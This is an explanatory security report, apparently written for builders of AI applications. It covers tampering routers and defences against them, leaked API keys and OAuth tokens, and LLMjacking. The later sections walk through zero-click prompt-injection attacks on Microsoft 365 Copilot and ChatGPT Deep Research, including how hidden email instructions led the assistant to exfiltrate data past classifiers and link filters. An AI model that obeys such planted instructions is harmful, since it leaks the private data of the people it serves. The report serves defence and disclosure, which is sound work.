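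The researchers tested four levels of alteration, from crude replacement of the whole reply to changes that left it reading naturally. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls at any level, and changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference. The agents' task success rates fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a programmer who looked only at the results might notice nothing.

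More cautious settings also blocked nothing. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but it enforces this by instructing the model. The router changes the reply after the model has written it, so the instruction has no effect. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that review went through the same router.

The 0% figure applies to agents that run without supervision. Fu and colleagues left out the Claude Code mode in which a person approves each step because they wanted to test automated behaviour. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. The study shows what happens when a router attacks but does not measure how often routers attack.

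### A gate on tool calls

The retailer can avoid the problem altogether by calling its hosts directly or through a gateway it runs itself. Builders who cannot do this, for example because a host does not sell to customers in their country, can still put a gate between the reply and the action. A gate is ordinary code that checks each tool call against a written policy and refuses anything the policy does not allow.

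Suppose a router changes the $40 kettle refund to $4,000. The retailer's gate would handle the call as follows.

1. It checks that this request allowed tools and that the call names one of them. It refuses any call it cannot read.
2. It fetches the order from the retailer's own database and confirms that the logged-in customer placed it.
3. It subtracts earlier refunds from the price paid, finds that at most $40 is left, and refuses to pay $4,000.
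4. If the amount had been acceptable, it would have sent the money to the original card, whatever destination the call gave.

The gate works here because the tool is narrow and the retailer holds the facts needed to check each request.

Coding agents are harder to protect because a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can do almost anything. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocked downloads from unlisted internet domains and installation of unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. When the researchers designed attacks to get past the gate's rules, all of them succeeded.

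An allow-list did much worse in the tests by Fu and colleagues, where it refused only 31% to 44% of harmful calls, largely because the attacks were different. The first set of attacks consisted of downloads and installations, which an allow-list can recognise. In the set used by Fu and colleagues, 123 of the 400 calls wrote or edited files, and a file can contain a security flaw without naming any domain or package. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how well an allow-list protects a coding agent.

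A gate also has to fail closed, meaning it refuses the action if the gate itself breaks. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that Claude Code does not do this by default. If a builder's checking script crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the normal permission process, and in a session with automatic approval it runs. Builders should test this by crashing the script on purpose before relying on it.

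### Screening and review by a second model

Screening scores each tool call by how unusual it looks and holds back those above a threshold. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89% of plain attacks and about half of the more careful ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. At a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day, that rate would send 67 honest customers to staff. When the threshold was raised to keep false alarms at 1%, screening caught 43.5% of plain attacks.

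A language model can review the tool calls instead. Fu and colleagues gave four models a summary of the task and the latest tool calls, and asked them to judge the next call. These models connected directly to their hosts, so the router could not alter their verdicts. The table gives the range of results across the four levels of alteration.

| Safeguard | Harmful calls refused | Harmless calls as a share of all refusals |
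|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

Even the best reviewer let through more than a third of the harmful calls. Newer models might do better, but they would still be checking only the call that arrived, and an altered call can look like a reasonable step in the task.

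Review is more useful for actions that can wait. The retailer could have a second model check the day's refunds before the payment company settles them, and pass unusual ones to staff. A false alarm would then delay a refund by a few hours without interrupting a conversation.

### Tamper-evident logs

After an attack, a log can show which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials that router could have read, though it cannot stop the attack. The log that Liu and colleagues tested stored the request, the reply, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the original reply. Each entry took about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 calls a day would add roughly 13 megabytes daily. Entries with long conversations would be larger.

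A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes Tuesday's record of the kettle refund, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, an intruder would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry. The retailer can detect even that if it copies the latest hash to a separate system each day.

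The log records the reply that reached the retailer, which may differ from the one the host sent. A router's customer usually has no account with the host and cannot ask for the host's copy. The log would therefore record the altered refund without showing that anyone had altered it.

### How a signed reply would expose a change

The host could close this gap by signing its replies. It would sign them with a private key and publish the matching public key so that anyone could check the signatures. Liu and colleagues compare the idea to DKIM, which lets mail servers check that an email came from the domain it names.

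The signature would need to cover four items:

- a hash of the request, which ties the reply to one question and reveals any instructions that the router added on the way
- the reply, including the name and details of every tool call, either in full or as a hash
- the model name, so that the router cannot pass off a cheaper model's signed reply as the one the customer ordered
- the time, so that the router cannot reuse an old reply

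The request should also contain a nonce, a random number that the application uses only once. Without it, two customers who typed the same words could produce the same request hash.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also bought a $65 toaster. The model generates a request for a $40 refund on the kettle, and the router changes this to $65 on the toaster. The retailer's gate would allow the change because the customer did buy the toaster at that price, but the signature check would reject it. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

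| Item | Signed by the host | Found by the application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request hash | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
| Reply hash | b27c (kettle, $40) | 60e1 (toaster, $65) | No match |
| Model name | The model ordered | The model ordered | Match |
| Time | 10:02:07 | Arrived at 10:02:09 | Recent enough |

The application hashes the reply text it received, finds that the result differs from the signed hash, and refuses to pay. The router could replace the signed hash with 60e1, but that would invalidate the signature, and the router cannot make a new one without the host's private key.

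The only attack left to the router is to remove the signature, which works if the application accepts unsigned replies. The application must therefore be configured in advance to treat a missing signature from this host as a failure. In *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the builder installs checking software that already contains the host's public key and this rule. The builder must get that software from a source the router does not control, or the router could supply its own key.

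Many hosts send a reply in pieces while the model is still generating it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes updating a running hash with each piece, so that a missing, added or reordered piece changes the final value. An application that issues refunds should wait for the final signature before it acts.

Guan notes that a valid signature cannot show that a reply is true, that the host added no hidden instructions, or that the host ran a particular set of weights. Signatures also do not protect secrets sent in requests. The 17 routers in the first study could have passed on validly signed replies and still copied the Amazon credentials.

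### Routers that translate formats

A signature over the exact text of a reply fails verification if a router changes that text, even for a good reason. Many routers, including LiteLLM, translate between hosts' formats, for example when an application that uses OpenAI's format requests a Claude model.

The host would sign the request it received and the reply it wrote, both in Anthropic's format. The retailer's application has only the versions in OpenAI's format. The field names and layout differ, so neither hash matches, and the application rejects a legitimate refund. Even a router that only reordered the fields or removed spaces would cause the same mismatch.

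Luo and colleagues solve part of the problem by signing only a reply's tool calls and the reason the model stopped, which their software first puts in a standard form. It leaves out the prose, which a router may reformat. In their tests, the check rejected every altered reply and none of 694 legitimate ones. The signing, checking and optional encryption added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took almost 18 seconds.

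However, the harmless changes in those tests only reordered fields and altered spacing. The researchers did not test translation between companies' formats, which matters most to a builder who uses several hosts. The retailer would also have to treat the prose in the model's reply as unchecked, so a router could still replace the model's refusal of a refund with a message saying the refund was on its way.

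Guan instead has the router sign a receipt for each change it makes. The receipts link the original request to the translated one, and the host's reply to the version the application receives. Receipts can cover any translation, but the application must trust the router to translate honestly, since a receipt does not prove that the two versions mean the same thing. This approach would mainly help a builder that trusts its own router and wants to detect changes by anyone else on the route.

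The simplest solution is to avoid translation. If the application uses each host's own format, the router can pass requests and replies along unchanged. The builder then has to write and maintain code for each format, which may be worthwhile for two hosts but less so for ten.

### Whether any major host signs its replies

No major host appears to offer signed replies that a customer can check. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls but does not sign them, and that Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs without signing individual calls. In November, Wu and colleagues wrote that checking signed replies still needed support that the ordinary router APIs they tested did not provide.

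Anthropic comes closest, by signing thinking blocks, the passages in which Claude reasons before it answers. When an application sends a block back in a later request, the signature lets Anthropic's API confirm that Claude wrote it. The retailer cannot use this signature to check a refund, because it covers the reasoning and is meant for Anthropic to verify.

At least one small host signs its replies. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says that every reply from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network identifier, the model, the prompt and the output. These fields do not include the time, so a builder would need to put a nonce in each prompt to detect an old reply.

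Signing took about 2 milliseconds per reply on the test gateway used by Luo and colleagues, so overhead is unlikely to be what stops hosts from signing. Hosts may see little benefit to themselves, since signatures mostly help people who buy through someone else. Signatures would also give anyone lasting proof that a host's model had produced an embarrassing reply. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit users, routers and hosts, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit.

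In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for a signature or a public page that confirms what the API returned. In *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, Flores (2026) proposes a technical standard for establishing which model and host produced a reply. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion, and no host has to adopt it.

### Routers in attested hardware

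Builders do not have to wait for hosts if a router's operator can prove that its software does not change replies. AEGIS, a prototype by Xie and colleagues, splits the router in two. A small relay program runs in an enclave, the sealed region that attestation relies on. This program handles the unencrypted text and can contact only the hosts on a fixed list it contains. Accounts, billing and the choice of host stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which receives only encrypted text and usage figures.

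The retailer would use it as follows.

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, and records the hash of the finished program in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The retailer, or a reviewer it trusts, reads the code, builds the program from it and confirms that the hash is the same.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the retailer's machine sends the router a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains this number, the hash of the running program and the identity of the encrypted connection.
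4. The retailer's program sends the customer's message only if all three are correct. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The relay passes the request to the host and the reply to the retailer without changing either.

The check happens before the retailer sends any data, so a dishonest operator never receives the order record. This protects secrets, which signing cannot do, as well as replies. The public log makes it hard for an operator to show one customer a harmless program and give another a different one.

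Xie and colleagues tried altering replies and stealing credentials. Both attacks worked against an ordinary router and failed against the prototype. The relay added 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 2 milliseconds came from the enclave and the checking program. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. A 4-megabyte request, such as one with photographs, took an extra 183 milliseconds. A model call usually takes a second or more, so customers would hardly notice the delay.

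The relay gains this protection by never translating formats, so the retailer would again have to write code for each host. The retailer would also still have to trust the hardware maker to have built the enclave correctly, and researchers have broken into other enclaves before. It would have to trust the host, which still reads everything, and the operator, which can refuse service and see the size and timing of each encrypted message. A skilled observer may be able to reconstruct some of the text from those sizes and timings.

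Xie and colleagues kept the relay's code to 851 lines so that customers could audit it. They planted ten flaws in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A small retailer could afford such a review, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The retailer would have to repeat the review when the relay changes, but not when the operator updates its billing or account software.

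## Google's API keys and Drift's access tokens: credentials that opened more than their owners expected

Builders also give out credentials on purpose. A map on a public web page needs a key that visitors can read, and many suppliers need an access token to do their work. The owner accepts the risk because the credential seems to allow very little. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, such credentials let strangers access private files, run up large AI bills and obtain other companies' passwords.

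### Google's map keys and Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A shop that wanted to show a Google map of its branches pasted a key into its web page's code. Google used the key to identify which project to bill, a project being Google's grouping of a customer's services, keys and charges. The key did not give access to private data.

Google later accepted the same kind of key for Gemini, its family of AI models. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon explains how this affected keys that were already public. The kitchenware retailer could have been affected in the following way.

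1. The retailer puts a map key on its store-finder page, as Google instructs. It keeps the default setting, which lets the key call every service enabled on the project.
2. Three years later, an employee enables the Gemini API on the same project to try out an idea.
3. The map key can now call Gemini as well. Google sends no warning.
4. A stranger copies the key from the page and uses it to read files the retailer has uploaded to Gemini, or to run the models at the retailer's expense.

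The employee might not even have known that the map key existed.

Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The full number was probably higher. The archive stores pages without running them, so it misses keys that load only when a browser runs the page, as Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keys on Doormats*.

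Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers had shown it Google's own keys, and then began to block the exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the broader changes that followed:

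- On 7 May 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time.
- On 19 June, it stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. Keys limited to named services, including Gemini, still worked.
- It scheduled the end of all old-style keys for September. Their replacements, called auth keys, belong to a service account (an identity for a program instead of a person) and can call only Gemini by default.

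The June change stopped forgotten map keys from becoming Gemini keys, but it came almost seven months after the report. In the meantime, developers reported large bills after thieves used their keys. One described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, and the owner of a small Canadian business described $10,000.

The fix also covers only Gemini. An old unrestricted key can presumably still call the other services enabled on its project, so the same problem could recur when Google adds another sensitive service. New keys are safer because Google's main console now requires developers to choose at least one restriction for each.

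### Drift: one chat tool, hundreds of customers' records

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that makes sales software. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth, a common standard for issuing access tokens. Under OAuth, a service like Drift often holds an access token for each customer, which may expire quickly, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

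In August 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 obtained these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group used them from 8 August until at least 18 August. The group counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large amounts of data, which it then searched for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

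The businesses had authorised a chat tool to read sales and support records. But people paste passwords and keys into support cases, so an intruder with the same access could also get into cloud accounts unrelated to Drift. Cursor's storage key had the same weakness a year later.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Revoking only the access tokens would not have been enough, because a thief with a working refresh token could have requested new ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. At that point, Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

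On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised. A customer who had disconnected Drift from everything on 20 August would have acted eight days before this advice.

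Like Salesloft, a builder whose assistant connects to customers' email or sales records holds access tokens for all of those customers. It should request the narrowest permissions that its features need and keep the tokens apart from the rest of its data. It also needs a tested way to revoke every token for every connected service at once.

### Vercel: an AI tool that an employee had tried

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, was not a customer of the AI company Context AI. But according to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context AI's consumer product with a work account. The product's agents could act in a user's other applications, and the employee had granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently allowed this.

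In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' access tokens. Shutting down a product does not cancel such tokens, because the service that issued them keeps accepting them until someone revokes them there.

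Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which protects its value from being read later. The attacker decrypted variables that some customers had left unmarked. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

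If the retailer had kept its API key for the model host in an unmarked variable, it could have lost the key through an AI tool it had never heard of. Deleting its Vercel project afterwards would not have helped. Vercel warned that a stolen key may still give access to the system it belongs to, so customers should replace their keys before deleting anything.

A company can prevent the first step by requiring an administrator to approve outside applications before staff connect them to work accounts. This will annoy people who want to try new tools, so the administrator has to answer requests quickly.

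### How thieves test and resell access

Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking* that the theft of model keys emerged in May 2024 and had become an organised trade by early 2026. Thieves find keys in public code and web pages, steal them from hosts such as Fireworks or through packages such as LiteLLM, and collect them with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that infostealers took from 5,871 machines and that a Telegram channel gave away in August 2026. The data included 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, OpenRouter and the model host Groq, as well as 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic accounts. A thief who copies such a token into another browser may be able to use the account without a password or a second login step.

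Thieves first check what a key can do by asking the host for a list of available models, then calling one. A detection rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when one long-lived key is used to do both on Amazon's model service within 15 minutes.

Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked working Amazon keys and recorded every attempt to use them. Strangers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case, according to GBHackers (2025).

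An account can run up an AI bill even if its owner does not use AI. In a case that the security company Fortinet observed and Red Sky Alliance recounts, a thief used a leaked administrator key for an Amazon account to create a new user, subscribe the account to paid models and run them at the owner's expense. Revoking the leaked key alone might have left the new user in place, so the owner of a stolen administrator key also has to look for accounts and keys the thief created.

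Some sellers put many hijacked accounts behind a single address, which hides the stolen credentials from buyers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced one marketplace, silver.inc, that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below list price and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. The operation looked for AI servers left open to the internet, tested them, and resold access.

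Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70–90% elsewhere. Some of this access comes from stolen keys, and some comes from fake accounts that sellers open to collect the free credits cloud companies offer new customers. A builder who buys from a very cheap router may be using either kind, and could lose service as soon as the victim or the host notices.

### What a stolen key can cost

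Suppose a thief steals the retailer's model key on a Friday evening and sells access to 50 people, each of whom runs a coding agent continuously. Each agent sends four requests a minute. A request has 80,000 input tokens, a little below the October average for agents on OpenRouter, and produces 1,000 output tokens.

The table uses Gemini 2.5 Pro prices from Unified.to's *How to get a Gemini API key*, which were $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in May 2026. Google planned to retire that model in October, and newer models have their own prices.

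| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 80,000 input tokens ($0.10) + 1,000 output tokens ($0.01) | $0.11 |
| One agent for a day | 5,760 requests × $0.11 | $633.60 |
| 50 agents for a day | 50 × $633.60 | $31,680 |
| 50 agents until Sunday evening | 2 × $31,680 | $63,360 |

Many hosts discount repeated text, which would reduce the total. At silver.inc's rates, buyers would pay about $25,000 to $38,000 for this use, while the thief pays nothing for the models.

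The retailer's own use is tiny in comparison. If a refund conversation takes three requests, each with 2,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, it costs 1.2 cents, and a thousand a day cost $12.

The weekend bill is of the same order as the $82,000 that one developer reported for 48 hours. Okta lists three other losses: $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 in credits for an organisation that tests AI, and nearly $1 million for a third victim. A theft can therefore cost far more than the owner's normal spending would suggest, though these cases do not show the typical cost because people publicise unusually large bills.

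### How many AI keys leak, and how long they work

GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked secrets, counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Its *AI secrets spread fast* reports that leaks of OpenRouter keys grew almost 48-fold. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's count depends on what its detector recognises, and that detecting a key does not prove that it worked or that anyone misused it.

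GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had found working in 2022 still worked four years later. That figure covers services of all kinds, so the rate for AI keys may be higher or lower.

Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for keys in September 2025 and tested the ones they found. They confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. OpenAI's keys had been public for less time, but its API is also newer than most of the other services.

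The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of credentials still visible on the sites had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Many owners had apparently removed the key from the page but left it active, as LiteLLM did in May 2026. OpenAI's customers quickly removed keys, with 71% fewer exposures after two weeks, but often failed to revoke them.

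### Keeping keys on the server

A model key should not be in a web page or a mobile app, because users can extract it. The builder's server should hold the key and call the host, as the retailer's server already does.

A key can still reach the page by accident. Before publishing a site, many developers use a build tool to combine their scripts into one large file, called a bundle. A misconfigured tool can copy a secret server setting into that file. Demir and colleagues found 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files in such bundles. A scanner that reads only the source code would miss these keys, because the code contains just the name of the setting. The retailer should therefore also scan the finished files before publishing them.

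Scanning only code misses credentials exposed elsewhere. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it studied arose entirely outside code, in places such as chat and collaboration tools. The thieves who used Drift's tokens searched support cases for exposed credentials, and a builder can run the same search before an attacker does.

Hiding the API key does little to prevent misuse if the server accepts requests from anyone. Cohen and Fogel list customer-support chatbots without logins or rate limits among the systems that attackers exploit. A stranger could send such a chatbot unlimited programming questions without the key. The retailer can limit each logged-in customer to, say, 30 messages an hour, which is plenty for getting help with a damaged product.

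### One key for each application, with limits

The retailer should have separate keys for the assistant, the complaint-sorting job and its developers' experiments. If one key leaks, the usage record shows which program it came from, and the retailer can revoke it without stopping the others. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on public platforms, found one developer who had put the same OpenAI key into three applications, all of which would need updating if the key were replaced.

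On Google's platform, separate keys were not enough, because enabling Gemini in a project gave every unrestricted key in that project access to it. If the retailer had kept its map key in a separate project, the key would not have gained that access. The retailer could also have restricted the key to the map service when creating it, which takes a minute or two.

Google lets customers limit a key kept on a server to a list of internet addresses, which might also have prevented the thefts from Uber and Cursor. This does not suit a key in a public web page, because the key has to work from every visitor's address. Google can restrict those keys to requests from a named website, but Leon notes that attackers can get round this.

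Okta says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers cap a key's usage. The retailer normally spends $12 a day, so it might set a daily cap of $50. The 50 coding agents would spend that in a little over two minutes, and the loss would end there if the host enforced the cap immediately.

The cap would also stop the assistant until someone replaced its key, so the retailer needs its contact form as a fallback. That interruption is a much smaller problem than a $63,360 bill. Billing alerts, which Google recommends, avoid the interruption but do not stop the spending. If an alert arrived while everyone was asleep, an eight-hour delay would cost more than $10,000.

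### Short-lived credentials

On some cloud platforms, programs can use a model service without a stored key. The platform identifies the program it is running and gives it a signed statement of that identity. The program exchanges the statement with the model service for a credential that works for perhaps an hour, then repeats the process. Developers therefore have no permanent key to paste into a file, and a thief can't find one in old traces.

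An intruder who controls the running program can still request credentials, so the program's permissions have to be narrow. The method also works only if the model service supports it. If the service accepts only API keys, the builder has to store one, preferably in a secret manager, which encrypts secrets and records who reads them.

Google's auth keys do not remove this need. They tie each request to a service account and limit what the key can do, but the key is still a stored string. Google says it can quickly disable auth keys that its systems find leaked, which helps only after the leak.

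Drift's customers would have gained little from shorter-lived access tokens alone, because the thieves had the refresh tokens too. Okta recommends keeping refresh tokens in a protected store and using proof of possession, which requires the application to show with each request that it holds a private key. A stolen token is then useless on its own. A thief with both the token and the key could still get in, which is a good reason to store them separately.

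### Replacing keys and rechecking permissions

Google's advice for a leaked key is to create a new one, update the application, check that it works, and only then disable the old key. This order avoids an interruption and is right for routine replacement. But if a thief is already using the key, each minute of delay in the example costs $22, and private files may be at risk. In that case, the retailer should disable the old key first and let the contact form take over.

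Replacing credentials every few months limits how long an unnoticed leak remains useful. It would not have solved the problem with the map keys, because each new key would have gone onto the same public page with the same permissions.

The builder therefore also has to recheck what its credentials can do. Before anyone enables a new service on a project, the retailer should list the project's keys and restrict any that work with every service. After the service is enabled, the retailer should test each public key against it and confirm that the key is rejected. Leon advises starting with the oldest keys, since developers are most likely to have published those when Google still called them safe.

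A provider can change how its keys work without the customer doing anything, so the retailer should repeat the test every few months and whenever the provider announces a change to its keys. On the same day, it can check access tokens by reviewing the outside applications connected to staff accounts. If nobody has used an application for three months, the retailer can revoke its token, and anyone who still needs the application can ask to reconnect it.

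## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: outside text that steers an assistant connected to company data

An AI assistant needs permission to read private data before it can answer questions about it. An attacker who can steer the assistant can use that permission without having to steal an access token, unlike the thieves in the Drift case. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, with one email.

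### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A request to a hosted model has labelled parts, such as the system prompt, the user's message and the results of tool calls. The host's software joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them. The labels become markers within that sequence, and training makes the model more likely to follow text under some markers than under others. Because this tendency is learned and no separate program decides which words count as instructions, unusual wording can defeat it.

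Databases once had a similar problem. Programs pasted customers' text into database commands, so a customer who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately. The British agency NCSC argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation and that builders may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

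Legitimate and malicious requests can also look alike. The kitchenware retailer wants its assistant to act on "please refund my kettle" in a customer's message but ignore a request for refunds in the gift-message field of an order, even though both are polite English sentences. Telling them apart is even harder in office email, because much of it consists of requests the reader is supposed to act on.

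A chatbot with no tools or private data can do little more than give a strange answer when it follows a stray instruction. The danger comes from what the builder connects to it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Copilot had all three parts of what Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these attacks across a dozen products, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

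### How one email got data out of Copilot

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can open and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider cannot use a company's Copilot but can email its staff.

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker's email sat unopened in an employee's inbox. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and the model followed the email's instructions. It put the most sensitive information it had been given into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried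 to load the image, it sent the address, including that information, to the attacker's server.

The researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot retrieved that email. Retrieval software usually splits documents into pieces and picks the pieces closest in meaning to the question. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with sections on several staff topics, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each, so that even a question about booking a holiday might set off the theft.

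Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack, but the researchers got past four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep text that contains instructions for an AI away from the model | The email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | It recognised the usual notation for links and images, but missed an alternative one |
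| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from listed addresses | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address that a request gave it |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | One instruction was to leave the email out, and the model followed it |

The researchers got past these defenses in stages. Their first version needed the employee to click a link. Switching to an image removed the need for a click, but the content security policy blocked the image. They then searched the allowed addresses and found a SharePoint service that would pass the request on, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service would pass it on without an invitation.

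The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat so far and any files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. It could not reach documents that the employee did not have permission to open, so a company that lets every employee read the salary files would have had more data at risk than one that restricts them.

### Why customers could not patch it

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and disclosed it publicly on 11 June. The company found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the score listed in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

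Customers had nothing to install, because the classifier, the link filter, the web page and the Teams service all belonged to Microsoft. A single fix protected every customer on the same day, but for four months customers depended on Microsoft to fix a problem they did not know about. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. A company could have reduced the possible loss by giving Copilot access to less data, or avoided it by switching Copilot off.

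Customers may also be unable to detect such a theft afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find private information in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and network logs might not have recorded it. A builder that gives a hosted agent access to email should therefore ask whether the host logs the agent's outgoing requests and lets customers see those logs.

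### ReLeak: three more ways out in 2026

On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an unread email, and Microsoft's injection filters blocked none of them. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, they differed in how the data left:

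- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched that address.
- Copilot saved a document with the data in a link, and a Microsoft background service later followed the link.
- Copilot ran a program in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access, and the program sent the data out directly.

The second and third routes used the features for writing files and running code, so each useful feature had also given data another way out. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, at least 87 days after it was reported.

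Another attack that year had already used Bing in this way. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June, the victim had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained search text that Copilot treated as instructions. Microsoft turned any web code in Copilot's answers into plain text to make it harmless, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image in the answer. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of allowed addresses, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

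EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all used a trusted Microsoft service as a relay. Microsoft fixed the individual routes, but it runs so many services that finding every possible relay is a large task, whereas a small builder has far fewer to check.

Researchers found all these flaws, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports no known use of ReLeak by criminals. Criminals are trying the general method, however. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. That finding does not show how often the emails worked.

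### postmark-mcp: a connector that copied the mail

Unlike the EchoLeak attacker, an attacker who controls a connector doesn't need to manipulate the model. Connectors link an assistant to another service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. One connector, postmark-mcp, let assistants send email through the mail company Postmark, but Postmark had not made it.

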